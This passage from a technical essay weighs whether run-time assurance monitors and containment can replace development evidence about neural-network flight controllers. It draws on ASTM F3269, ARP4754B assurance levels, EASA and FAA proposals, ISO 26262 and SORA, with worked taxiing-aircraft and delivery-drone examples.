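The second premise rests on the mathematics of recoverable sets and safety filters. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an assured RTA mechanism guarantees safety regardless of which controller it supervises, so verifying safety gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. A network with a billion weights needs the same braking check as one with a thousand. Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treat the learned component as F3269's complex function and accept that it "may still contain surprises", provided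 these do not affect the system's safety.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that already works this way. It lets people anywhere upload code to run on its small wheeled robots. The operators could not realistically verify every upload, so they treat the code as a black box, require no evidence about it, and use a barrier-function filter to prevent collisions. This shows that a filter can fully replace evidence about the code in practice. But the operators risk only a robot, so it does not show that the approach is good enough for an airliner on a runway.

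For the third premise, engineers can verify each part separately, under stated assumptions about what it receives from the others, and then join the results. Take the taxiing aircraft at 10 metres per second on dry concrete, with its trigger threshold of 27 metres:

- The input manager guarantees that the position reading is within 3 metres of the truth.
- The monitor assumes this and triggers at a reading of 27 metres, so the true distance is at least 24 metres.
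- The switch and the brakes guarantee that the aircraft covers at most 4 metres before the brakes bite, which leaves at least 20.
- The recovery function assumes at least 20 metres and guarantees a stop within that distance.

The network does not appear anywhere in this chain, which is the whole attraction of the approach.

Hook and colleagues also respond to the worry that RTA allows untested software onto an aircraft. They point out that conventional software is not exhaustively tested either, and that developers use quality steps and checklists to raise confidence in it. They then claim that if engineers have tested a capability and shown it to be safe in a particular context, they can argue that it is safe even if nobody followed a design assurance process. But regulators ask for development assurance because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one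 in a billion hours. The argument for RTA does not need such a strong claim, and it is more convincing when it relies on the monitor.

### Moving the level to the monitor

ASTM tells the designer to assess the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause, and to set the assurance level of the RTA components accordingly. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the RTA components must have the level the complex function would have needed, so if the function would have needed level A, the RTA components need it too.

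Crossing the hold line in front of a landing airliner is catastrophic, so the taxiing aircraft's input manager, monitor, switch and braking function must all be assured to level A. If the aircraft moved only around an empty apron, where the same failure might be minor, these parts would need only level D. The rule therefore prevents a developer from excusing an unassured network by adding an equally unassured monitor.

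F3269 sets no level for the network in either case. ASTM distinguishes requirements, which use "shall" and which a designer must meet to comply, from best practices, which use "should". The requirements cover the RTA components and their timing, limits and coverage. ASTM's advice to design, test and validate the complex function so that it performs as intended is only a best practice, as is its warning against using RTA to make up for a poor one. A company could apparently comply with F3269 without producing any development evidence about its network. This is probably the document's best support for full substitution, though a regulator can still ask for more evidence.

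### Shrinking the operation to fit the coverage

The second premise is false wherever the monitor or the recovery function does not work. F3269 therefore restricts where the aircraft may operate.

Designers first define the intended scope, which is everything they want the complex function to do. They describe it in whatever dimensions suit the case, and Nagarajan and colleagues suggest speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range. The designers then compare the intended scope with the RTA coverage, and either close each gap or forbid operation in it. The permitted scope is what remains, and ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the RTA system is used only within it.

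For the taxiing aircraft, the result might look like this. The conditions are illustrative.

| Intended condition | Recovery function assured? | Monitor assured? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete, up to 15 m/s | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Wet concrete, up to 10 m/s | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Wet concrete, 10 to 15 m/s | No, braking untested | Yes | Speed limit of 10 m/s when wet |
| Ice | No | Yes | Forbidden |
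| Beside a terminal that blocks satellite signals | Yes | No, position unreliable | Forbidden until the designers add another position source |

The network's ability does not affect the table. Even if the network could steer well on ice, the aircraft must stay parked, because nobody has shown that the brakes can stop it on that surface. A developer who chooses RTA needs less evidence about the network but must give up some operations, unless the developer can build better monitors and recovery functions.

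### How F3269 widened between 2017 and 2021

The first edition, from 2017, treated RTA as close to a last resort. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the earlier text reserved RTA for functions that could not pass conventional certification with reasonably practicable effort. The 2017 text assumed that the complex function "will not be certified" and concluded that such a function could not be the only means of keeping the aircraft safe.

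In 2021, ASTM removed the restriction to hard cases and added the formal definition of coverage and the description of RTA as an alternative to design-time assurance. A complex function, defined in 2017 as software whose behaviour is hard to predict, is now any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted design assurance. The new edition may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems, and a person may act as either the complex function or the recovery function. The monitor, originally meant to watch the aircraft's state, may now also check the complex function's output.

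ASTM also deleted a remark that repeated takeovers in a single mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. The 2021 edition directs designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, which is useful but does not serve the same purpose. A network can perform very badly without any false alarms if the monitor is right to intervene each time.

Nagarajan and colleagues write that developers could make upgrades more easily after certification. They could also use parts such as car components with long service histories but no aviation paperwork, and commercial products whose source code is unavailable.

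The appendices contain more ambitious examples. In one, contributed by FAA software specialist Mike Vukas, an autopilot keeps learning in flight. The RTA system intervenes if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot, as a second backup, can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's learning assurance guideline will not cover systems like this, so supporters of RTA can fairly say that it offers a route for designs that learning assurance cannot yet handle.

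Regulators have shown interest in RTA but are still some way from accepting it. An FAA presentation on joint work with NASA and the Defense Department called RTA "key to safe automation". When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. No regulator seems to have adopted that edition since then as a general route to approval for learned components.

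### The light-aircraft autopilot

Hook and colleagues were concerned with the danger of flying in light aircraft. They estimated that between 2001 and 2010, people in American light aircraft were more than 11 times as likely to die per mile as people in cars. Loss of control caused over 40% of the fatal accidents. An FAA committee estimated that fitting autopilots to the more than 100,000 light aircraft equipped to fly on instruments would halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in poor visibility. But a simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, more than some owners' aircraft were worth. Hook and colleagues attributed much of this price to the cost of certification. Cheap autopilots already existed for home-built and experimental aircraft, but they lacked the development records required for certification.

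In this situation, demanding full evidence about the autopilot could cost lives, because owners go on flying without one. The authors therefore proposed to pair a cheap autopilot with a certified monitor that disconnects it and hands control to the pilot. They sketched an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
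| The pilot is responsible for the safety of the aircraft | The pilot's training and certification |
| Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time | Safety-critical certification of the RTA system |
| The autopilot cannot operate in an unsafe region of flight | An assured monitor, and proof that the aircraft is controllable within a defined region |
| The autopilot cannot cause a loss of control | An assured monitor that disconnects early enough, and a qualified pilot with time to respond |

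Nothing in the right-hand column concerns the autopilot's own software. However, Hook and colleagues say the autopilot "need not be a total black box", and that the complete case is better with some evidence that the autopilot works in part of the flight envelope, under stated conditions such as reliable sensor inputs. They also want developers to design the autopilot with RTA in mind, or to modify its code to give the monitor access to its calculations. Nagarajan and colleagues read this as allowing partial credit for whatever development assurance the complex function already has.

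The pilot's reaction time belongs in the calculation of the trigger threshold. Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft*, worked this out for a simplified aircraft that can only roll. A bank of more than 90 degrees counts as unsafe, and full use of the controls changes the roll rate by 90 degrees per second, every second. The air also resists the roll. If the autopilot disconnects while the aircraft is rolling outwards at p degrees per second, and the pilot applies full opposite control after t seconds, the bank increases by a further

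p/2 − 22.5 × ln(1 + p·e^(−2t)/45) degrees

At 40 degrees per second, the aircraft rolls a further 5.7 degrees after the autopilot disconnects if the pilot reacts instantly, 13.6 if the reaction takes half a second, and 20 if the pilot never reacts and the air alone stops the roll. The monitor must therefore disconnect the autopilot by about 84, 76 or 70 degrees of bank, respectively. A designer who doubts that the pilot will react can choose 70 degrees. Thresholds are harder to set for a real aircraft because rolling also affects its speed, height and direction, and Skoog and Hook acknowledge that considering roll in isolation is unrealistic.

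The first flight tests used a small drone. The researchers deliberately gave its autopilot unreliable position data, which would send the drone out of control whenever the data failed. A monitor compared each position with the one before it and handed control to a human pilot when the two were too far apart. Hook and colleagues call the results limited but successful.

The most useful findings were about the pilot. The monitor tripped several times on each flight, and the handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. F-16 pilots testing the automatic ground collision system similarly believed they had flown recoveries that the system had started. After trying delayed alerts on the drone, the researchers concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and aggressive warning of every handover. The tests showed that the switching worked, but they provide little evidence about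 unexpected failures because the failure was planted in advance and the monitor was designed to catch it.

Skoog and Hook's report also includes Adaptive Aerospace Group's plan for trials on its own Cessna R182. The aircraft already had a certified autopilot, but it took no account of airspeed, so it could stall the aircraft by holding a climb with too little power. A monitor that checked airspeed would catch this, whether or not the autopilot was certified. The proposed monitor would disconnect the autopilot at conservative limits, such as a bank of 30 degrees or, with the flaps up, a speed below 80 knots, which is 20 knots above the stall. The company planned to install a second, uncertified autopilot that its manufacturer could deliberately program to malfunction. The report does not represent FAA policy, and it notes that only discussions with the FAA could settle whether even the disconnect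 switch was certifiable.

The safety argument for this project does not carry over easily to the cargo aircraft. Hook and colleagues wanted to add a helpful device to an aircraft that people already fly, without reducing confidence in it. A licensed pilot stays in charge, and the alternative is often no autopilot at all. On the cargo aircraft, a learned controller replaces the onboard pilot. The safety case therefore cannot rely on a pilot's certification, and the recovery function has to supply that evidence too.

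### The premises in dispute

The claim that the monitor bounds the whole aircraft holds only if the monitor can detect the danger. It can easily check the aircraft's position against a surveyed runway boundary, but a baggage cart left on the taxiway is not on any map. If the monitor needs a camera and a second neural network to detect the cart, it is no longer simple enough for ordinary certification, and the third premise fails as well. The claim also requires a safe fallback, such as stopping on the taxiway, which is not possible for an aircraft at 3,000 metres.

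People also disagree about whether a monitor's protection holds "whatever the learned component commands" over years of service. A monitor that misses one demand in ten thousand protects well against a network that rarely misbehaves, but much less well against one that misbehaves on every trip. Regulators would then still need evidence about how often the network misbehaves.

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and accept that RTA can increase a system's cost, the testing and evidence required for certification, and the number of parts that can fail. They advise against using it where a simple controller would suffice or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also say that RTA is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller's safety, but do not specify how much confidence is enough or what evidence would establish it.

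## The case for requiring evidence on the learned component as well

Aviation already has a rule that suggests how much evidence about the main controller is enough. Where two independent functions would both have to go wrong before people die, ARP4754B allows developers to do less work on one of them, but normally no less than level C requires. People who think a monitor should replace only part of the evidence about a network can point to this rule. For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor could lower the network's level from A to C, but no further.

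### One function at A or two at B

The rule concerns what ARP4754B calls a functional failure set, meaning the functions whose development errors would have to combine to produce a particular failure. The taxiing aircraft crosses the line only if the network keeps it rolling and the runtime assurance manager also fails to stop it. These two are therefore the members of the set. A function that could cause the catastrophe alone would need level A. When there are several members, developers have two options:

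1. Develop one member to level A.
2. Develop two members to level B.

Under either option, every other member needs the level that matches the worst effect its own errors could have, but no lower than C. These rules apply only if the members are independent. Developers cannot go below one member at A or two at B by splitting a function repeatedly. For a hazardous failure, the minimums are one level lower, with one member at B or two at C and the others no lower than D.

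For the hold line, the possibilities look like this.

| Arrangement | Network | Monitor and braking | Second independent way to stop | Allowed by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member at A | C | A | Not needed | Yes |
| Two at B, including the network | B | B | Not needed | Yes |
| Two at B, with the network as a third member | C | B | B | Yes |
| Monitor only | None | A | Not needed | No |

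The second arrangement cannot use a network for now, because EASA will not accept learned items at level B. The third needs another conventional system that can stop the aircraft, such as a separate braking channel with its own position source. Most developers would probably choose the first. ASTM's practice appears to permit the arrangement in the last row.

Level C is a minimum, and the network's own errors can require a higher level. Suppose a wrong turn on the apron could kill a member of the ground crew. The boundary monitor does not check for this, so the network's error alone could cause the death. An assessor would probably class the error as hazardous, which would put the network at level B. To return to level C, the developers would need a second monitor that limits steering near people.

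DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, also gave credit for monitoring. Developers could lower a monitored function to the level warranted by its loss if the monitor kept the full level, detected the faults it was meant to detect, and kept working when the function failed. If the taxiing aircraft loses its network, it stops and waits. That loss might be a minor failure, which would put the network at level D, but the minimum in ARP4754B raises it to C.

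For ordinary software, moving from Level A to Level C removes only nine DO-178C objectives. Most of the reduction in work comes from needing fewer independent checks and less structural coverage, and needing less coverage saves little work for a neural network. Most of the work on requirements, data and testing would remain.

That work is worth doing even if the monitor is sound, because the monitor covers only the dangers that engineers thought of. Writing requirements for the network and testing it against them is one of the main ways to discover others, such as the wrong turn on the apron. A developer who treats the network as a black box has fewer chances to find out that the list of monitors is incomplete. For the hold line alone, the work adds little, since the monitor compares a position with a map and better training data would not change the braking distance.

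### EASA's proposals and what mitigation can excuse

EASA's first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, grew out of a 2024 concept paper in which EASA divided the subject into four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors, and AI safety risk mitigation. Trustworthiness analysis includes the ordinary safety assessment. AI assurance includes learning assurance and explainability (giving people a usable account of how the system reached its output). One of the paper's worked examples is an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing.

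According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, learning assurance requires developers to show that their data suits the intended operation, measure performance on independent data, and quantify how far the network's error could grow on new inputs. Developers must also show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. For the taxi network, the data would have to cover worn lines and wet surfaces, and the developers would have to repeat some tests on the aircraft's computer.

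EASA expected that some developers would be unable to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability, which would leave some risk. Mitigation comes after those steps to deal with that risk, and one method EASA suggested is a monitor with a conventional backup. Mitigation may therefore make up for objectives that a developer has met only in part, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or the security analysis.

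Suppose the taxi network's developers can put a useful limit on its error in daylight but not at dusk in the rain. Under the 2024 scheme, they could report the gap and rely on the boundary monitor to cover it, but they would still have to attempt the objective and show where they fell short. Mitigation can therefore reduce what a developer has to achieve, but the network keeps its assigned level and the objectives that come with it. Supporters of full substitution would let the developers skip the attempt.

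In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its 2025 proposal, which would adjust the assurance requirements according to two criteria, how much authority the AI system has and how much its failure would affect safety. A monitor could matter under the second criterion, because a monitored failure may do less harm, but it is not a separate criterion. EASA also says it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first and will not allow safety-related ones to keep learning in operation.

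This still appears to conflict with EASA's refusal to lower a level merely because a learned component sits inside a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the component must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. EASA most likely means that developers assign the level once, taking the architecture into account, and cannot lower it again later. If it instead means the level the hazard would require without a monitor, the taxi network stays at level A and EASA will not accept it. The difference decides whether developers get any credit for a monitor in Europe, so it would help them if EASA stated which it means.

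The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI components must meet the same standards as other critical parts, and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also objects to giving AI systems even limited operational authority in such settings. This position goes well beyond asking for some evidence about the network, because the association would reject a monitored network that nobody can interpret, however good the monitor was.

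The general framework does not yet change the rules for particular kinds of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. The job is large, since EASA's terms of reference cover air taxis, aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and more. The second proposal does not seem to have come out yet. When EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed the first proposal and its newest concept paper but not the second proposal.

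### A guideline that stops at level C

Developing a network to level C also requires agreement on what level C means for a network. ED-324/ARP6983, the joint learning assurance guideline, is supposed to define this, but the first issue is still a draft. EUROCAE has set June 2027 as the date for the supporting information, the worked use cases, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

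The August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE describe the seventh draft of the guideline, which the committee was still revising after about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot. Developers first carry out the usual hazard assessment, which leads to an item level. They can use the guideline only if that level is C or below, and the level then determines which objectives apply and what evidence they must produce.

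The slides do not describe a separate credit for architectural mitigation, in which other parts of the system limit the harm a component can do. Any such credit would have to come earlier, when developers allocate levels under ARP4754B. That would fit Bezzecchi and colleagues' account that the system-level safety assessment stays largely unchanged. The slides are slightly imprecise here, because a hazard assessment gives a level for a function, whereas the limit of C applies to an item. The published text may be clearer.

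On this reading, the two documents complement each other. An independent monitor at level A could allow the taxi network to drop to level C, where the guideline could apply. Developers of critical functions would not have to wait for a way to assure a network to level A, which may be many years off.

However, the first issue does not cover reinforcement learning, so a controller that learned to taxi by trial and error would have no agreed way to meet level C, no matter how good its monitor was. An engineer who supports RTA could reasonably object that the minimum amounts to a ban on such controllers. The ban would not make the aircraft safer if the monitor covered every hazard, and the developers could not produce the missing evidence.

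Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different objection. It is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measured properties of the deployed model: its precision, its expected error and the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small input changes, how completely the data covers the valid inputs, and its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions. A developer could follow a careful process and still produce a network that misreads wet paint. If the tests included wet paint, the FAA's approach would catch that error more directly.

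### The FAA's questions about runtime assurance

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which dates from 2024, lists RTA as a subject for research. The FAA asked three questions about it:

- Have the designers built the model that evaluates the system's behaviour correctly?
- If the secondary system can guarantee safety, why is it only the backup?
- How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

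The learned component is easy to justify on the taxiway, because the backup, full braking, keeps the aircraft safe but never gets it to the runway. It is harder to justify where the backup could do the whole job, as with the simpler flight controller on the Boeing 777. The designers then have to show that the learned component's benefits justify the extra risk and the cost of the monitor.

The FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, which would mean 2027 to 2029. It also planned to evaluate runtime assurance at the end of 2025 and to issue one or more papers in early 2026 on stable policy for particular AI uses. The roadmap did not commit the FAA to accepting a monitor in place of evidence about a network.

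The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on the cruising-altitude network gives little support to the idea that runtime assurance can fully replace evidence on the learned component. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax its requirements for the network because it was only one part of the software. Collins had to describe the network's design, intended conditions, training data and training process, and supply test results. Pilot oversight may have helped keep the function at level D, but Collins still had to provide the evidence required at that level.

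Two reports from 2026 show what FAA-funded researchers are considering, but the FAA has not adopted their conclusions.

The June report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It groups RTA with contingency management, planning what the aircraft will do when something goes wrong. The researchers assessed both alongside methods for checking the model itself. They concluded that engineers need better ways to manage a model's uncertainty and that real-time monitoring needs more research. These conclusions are closer to treating RTA as a supplement to evidence about the model than as a replacement for it.

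### A level A argument for runway alignment

The July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), is much more specific. It sets out how developers might argue that a network is safe to use in a function whose failure could be catastrophic. The system is hypothetical, and the researchers, who work for GE companies, assumed level A to test their method on a hard case.

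The system keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit. In each unit, a filter removes unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system calculates a correction from the three pairs of estimates, and the autopilot carries it out.

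The argument is based on the three Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are exploring for software that existing standards do not suit. Developers must show that the product has all three properties.

| Property | What developers must show | Example from the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements capture what people want the system to do, and the training data suits the foreseeable conditions | The network must calculate the aircraft's angle to the centreline during approach and landing |
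| Correctness | The network meets its requirements, both after training and on the aircraft's computer | Engineers test it on qualification data that they keep separate from the development data |
| Innocuity | Nothing in the network beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect | Every known way the network could contribute to harm has a requirement that deals with it |

The last property is the hardest to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that don't trace to a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to harm and write a requirement to address each one. Some of these requirements apply to the network. For instance, its training data must include all known variations in the images that could affect its output, except deliberate attacks.

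Other requirements apply to the system that receives the network's output. A network can always be wrong about an ordinary image it has not seen before, and a single unit cannot detect the error. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. For example, at ten cycles per second, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second would travel 30 metres before the announcement.

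The design therefore requires both evidence about the network and a check on it during operation. Unlike the taxi monitor, which compares the aircraft's position with a surveyed line, this check compares three networks with each other. If all three make the same mistake, they agree, and no announcement follows. The check depends on the networks tending to make different mistakes, so developers need evidence about the networks to trust it.

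Announcing the fault also replaces one failure with another that is just as severe, because the paper's hazard assessment rates both misleading corrections and the loss of corrections as catastrophic. Under the old DO-178B rule, the monitored function would stay at level A, the level required when its loss is catastrophic. A pilot might still take over, but in one of the paper's two versions of the system, no human can override it. That version would need another way to steer before a monitor could receive certification credit.

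The supporting evidence is thin so far. The example network was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its combined squared error was between four and six times as large on night images as in the other conditions. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, but the proposed design also has cameras on the nose and left wing, whose views would look different. These limits matter less than they would in a real application, since the purpose was to work out the argument, but nobody has yet supplied level A evidence for it.

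Paul and colleagues acknowledge that several hard questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the approach, including how to assign a network a failure probability as engineers do for a sensor, how to test whether data represents a complex environment, and how to detect a network's failures during operation. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. RTA designers have the same difficulty when choosing what to monitor.

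### How road vehicles split the burden

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows a bigger reduction than ARP4754B. Its integrity levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation. QM (quality management) is below A and requires ordinary quality control, with no safety requirements from the standard. Engineers can split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts as C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

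The last split resembles full substitution. If a carmaker put the taxi network in a car park shuttle, with a simple braking monitor at level D, the network might need only QM. Aviation's rule would keep it at aviation's level C. When engineers split a requirement between a function and the safety mechanism that protects against its errors, ISO 26262 also advises giving the mechanism the higher level. The split doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures.

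Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends a similar design, the doer/checker pattern, which he and Michael Wagner described in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). The doer contains the complicated driving software, and a simpler checker, built to a higher integrity level, shuts the doer down when it behaves dangerously. If the checker catches a fault in the doer, the main effect is that the vehicle may not complete its journey. The vehicle still needs a way to stop safely after the shutdown.

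Even so, carmakers would have to examine a network at QM. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a software bug or a failed chip, but a network can work exactly as built and still mistake a shadow for a clear road. That kind of error falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which requires carmakers to find the situations in which a system performs inadequately and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A checker can help them meet this standard, but they still have to investigate where the network goes wrong.

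## The case for matching evidence to the risk of the operation

The taxi network would need far less evidence on an empty apron than near a busy runway. Some regulators and engineers apply this as a general rule. They ask how much harm the operation could do, and they accept less evidence about the flight software if something reliable keeps the aircraft where it can do little harm. A runtime assurance manager that enforces those limits therefore justifies requiring less of that evidence.

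Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that such a manager could limit the area, height, speed or duration of a flight without monitoring the learned component.

### How SORA sets the requirements

Drone operators in Europe already work under a rule of this kind, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It covers flights risky enough to need permission but not a fully certified aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, released the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European text is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

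The method aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly look out for each other, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) explains in its own edition, *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, that JARUS chose these values so that drones would put bystanders at no more risk than crewed aviation does.

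There are ten steps:

1. The operator describes the aircraft, the route and the surroundings.
2. The aircraft's size, its top speed and the highest population density below give a ground risk class from 1 to 10.
3. The operator may lower this class, for example by flying when fewer people are about or by softening the impact of a crash. If it stays above 7, the aircraft needs certification.
4. The airspace gives an air risk class from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft.
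5. The operator may lower this class too, by restricting where and when the drone flies.
6. The remaining air risk determines how good the drone's means of avoiding other aircraft must be.
7. The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI.
8. The operator works out how reliably the drone must stay out of neighbouring areas. This is the containment requirement, which can be low, medium or high.
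9. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, training and procedures.
10. The operator collects the evidence and submits it to the authority.

The higher an operation's SAIL, the less often it is allowed to lose control. Under EASA's rules on flight testing, a designer who relies on testing alone needs at least 30, 300 or 3,000 hours without a loss of control to support SAIL I, II or III respectively. The 300 hours for SAIL II support, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one loss of control per 100 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

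Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the rate can vary so much. Suppose one loss of control in 10,000 over remote land kills somebody. An operation that loses control once in 100 hours then causes one death per million hours, which is the limit. Over land with a thousand times as many people, perhaps one loss in ten would kill somebody, so the operation could lose control only once in 100,000 hours. The risk to people on the ground is the same in both cases, but the second operator has to supply much more evidence.

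### What containment requires

This calculation fails if the drone strays from the remote land and flies over a town. Containment allows the operator to calculate the SAIL without counting the town, but it does not lower the SAIL.

EASA divides the space into zones that correspond closely to the limits in an RTA system. The drone normally stays within the flight geography. Around that lies a contingency volume, where the crew or the aircraft must act to bring the flight back or land safely. The outer edge of this volume is a trigger threshold. If the drone crosses it, the flight must end immediately, and the drone must come down within a strip of ground called the ground risk buffer. The outer edge of the buffer is the limit that the drone must never cross.

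For low containment, no single failure that is likely to occur during the drone's life may take it out of the contingency volume. The designer can instead show that the drone would leave less than once in 1,000 flight hours. Medium containment adds two requirements about the buffer:

- "No single failure" of the drone "or of any external system supporting the operation" may take it beyond the buffer.
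- If a mistake in developing software or electronic hardware could directly take the drone beyond the buffer, that item must be "developed to an industry standard or methodology recognised as adequate" by the authority.

High containment tightens the first figure to once in 10,000 hours, and EASA itself must verify the design.

The words "external system" rule out some obvious designs, such as an autopilot and a geofence that rely on the same satellite receiver. A false position could then send the drone towards the town without the geofence detecting a problem. EASA suggests an independent flight termination system, a second emergency flight controller or a tether. The UK CAA's *COR*, which covers containment, has almost the same two clauses, and the CAA also accepts a fail-safe monitor that reacts when a critical function such as navigation fails.

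For a learned component, the software clause matters more than the single-failure clause. EASA defines a failure as something that stops a part from working as intended, and says errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves. A network that executes correctly but misidentifies a road as a river has therefore not "failed", so the single-failure clause alone would not cover this error.

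SORA also has something the aviation rules for larger aircraft lack, a published rate of exchange between evidence about the aircraft and evidence about its containment. For a drone of up to 3 metres, without assuming that roofs protect people, the containment requirements are:

| Average density nearby (people per km²) | SAIL I or II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V or VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
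| Under 5,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 50,000 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| No limit | Not allowed | Not allowed | Medium | Low |

Large outdoor crowds within a kilometre can raise the containment requirement. Near a dense city, an operator could combine high containment with SAIL II, or meet the stricter objectives of SAIL IV and need only low containment. How much containment each SAIL requires is partly a matter of judgement. In its slides for the 2023 consultation, EASA described version 2.5 as fully compatible with the previous version except that it lowered the containment requirement.

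### One drone on two routes

A delivery drone with a learned flight controller might fly either of two routes. One crosses forest and large farms with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, and the other crosses suburbs with up to 5,000. On both routes, the drone, which is 3 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second, flies at a height of 100 metres in airspace of air risk class b, where it seldom meets crewed aircraft.

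The area near the remote route also counts. It extends 5.4 kilometres, the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed. Suppose it averages 2,000 people per square kilometre.

| | Remote route | Suburban route |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 3 | 6 |
| SAIL | II | V |
| Development standard for the flight software | None | Required if its errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure |
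| Evidence that the design is sound | The authority may accept the designer's statement | An EASA type certificate |
| Containment | Medium | Low |

On the remote route, the designer can fit an independent termination system that cuts the motors when the drone leaves the permitted volume. A network error alone then cannot take the drone past the buffer. On the most natural reading of the rule, the development standard therefore applies to the termination software, not the network. Because a learned controller is a novel feature, the authority could still ask for a short written explanation, with diagrams, of how the design limits the harm from likely failures.

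How much certification credit the monitor earns depends on the wording of each route's rule. On the remote route, the containment rule covers software whose errors could "directly lead" to an escape, which excludes a network behind a working monitor. On the suburban route, the SAIL V rule covers software whose errors "may cause or contribute to" a serious failure. The network could contribute to such a failure even if the monitor would also have to fail, so the network must meet a recognised standard too. Evidence about the monitor therefore seems able to fully replace evidence about the network on the remote route, but on the suburban route EASA is closer to those who want evidence about both.

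The drone needs enough room to come down after the termination system stops its motors, just as the taxiing aircraft needs enough room to brake. As a starting point, EASA makes the buffer as wide as the maximum height of the permitted volume, which would be at least 100 metres here. If the motors stop at 100 metres, the drone takes about 4.5 seconds to fall to the ground and travels 135 metres forward. A one-second delay adds another 30 metres. These figures ignore air resistance and wind, but they show why medium containment requires the operator to allow for delays, weather and the way the drone comes down. The wider buffer must also have fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, or the ground risk class goes up.

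The network still has to work reasonably well. EASA counts an unplanned flight termination as a loss of control, even if it happens inside the permitted volume. If the network let the drone stray once every ten hours and the termination system ended the flight every time, the drone would never reach the suburbs, but the operation would lose control ten times as often as SAIL II allows. A designer could add a recovery function that turns the drone back while it is still in the contingency volume, because EASA treats that as an abnormal situation still under control.

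EASA uses the average population nearby because it assumes that an out-of-control drone flies in a random direction. That assumption may suit learned components badly. A network that navigates by camera might make the same mistake every time, such as following a road, and roads tend to lead to towns. The average would then understate the risk of an escape, so good containment would matter even more.

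### ALAADy and the geofence

The German Aerospace Center developed its cargo drone for flights over unpopulated land in the Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy) project. The drone's safety argument depends on a monitored geofence. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is leaving the permitted area, it triggers flight termination, and the aircraft comes down where there should be no people.

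ALAADy applies the argument to a concrete design, in which the monitor uses only the aircraft's position and the boundary. Engineers can formally verify such a small monitor far more easily than the complete flight software. But the design supports a claim only about where the aircraft can come down, not about how well the flight software works or whether a regulator would accept a learned controller at a higher level. It is also of little use for a cargo route over a town, where bringing down a heavy aircraft could cause the accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

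### Comparing the monitor with design evidence

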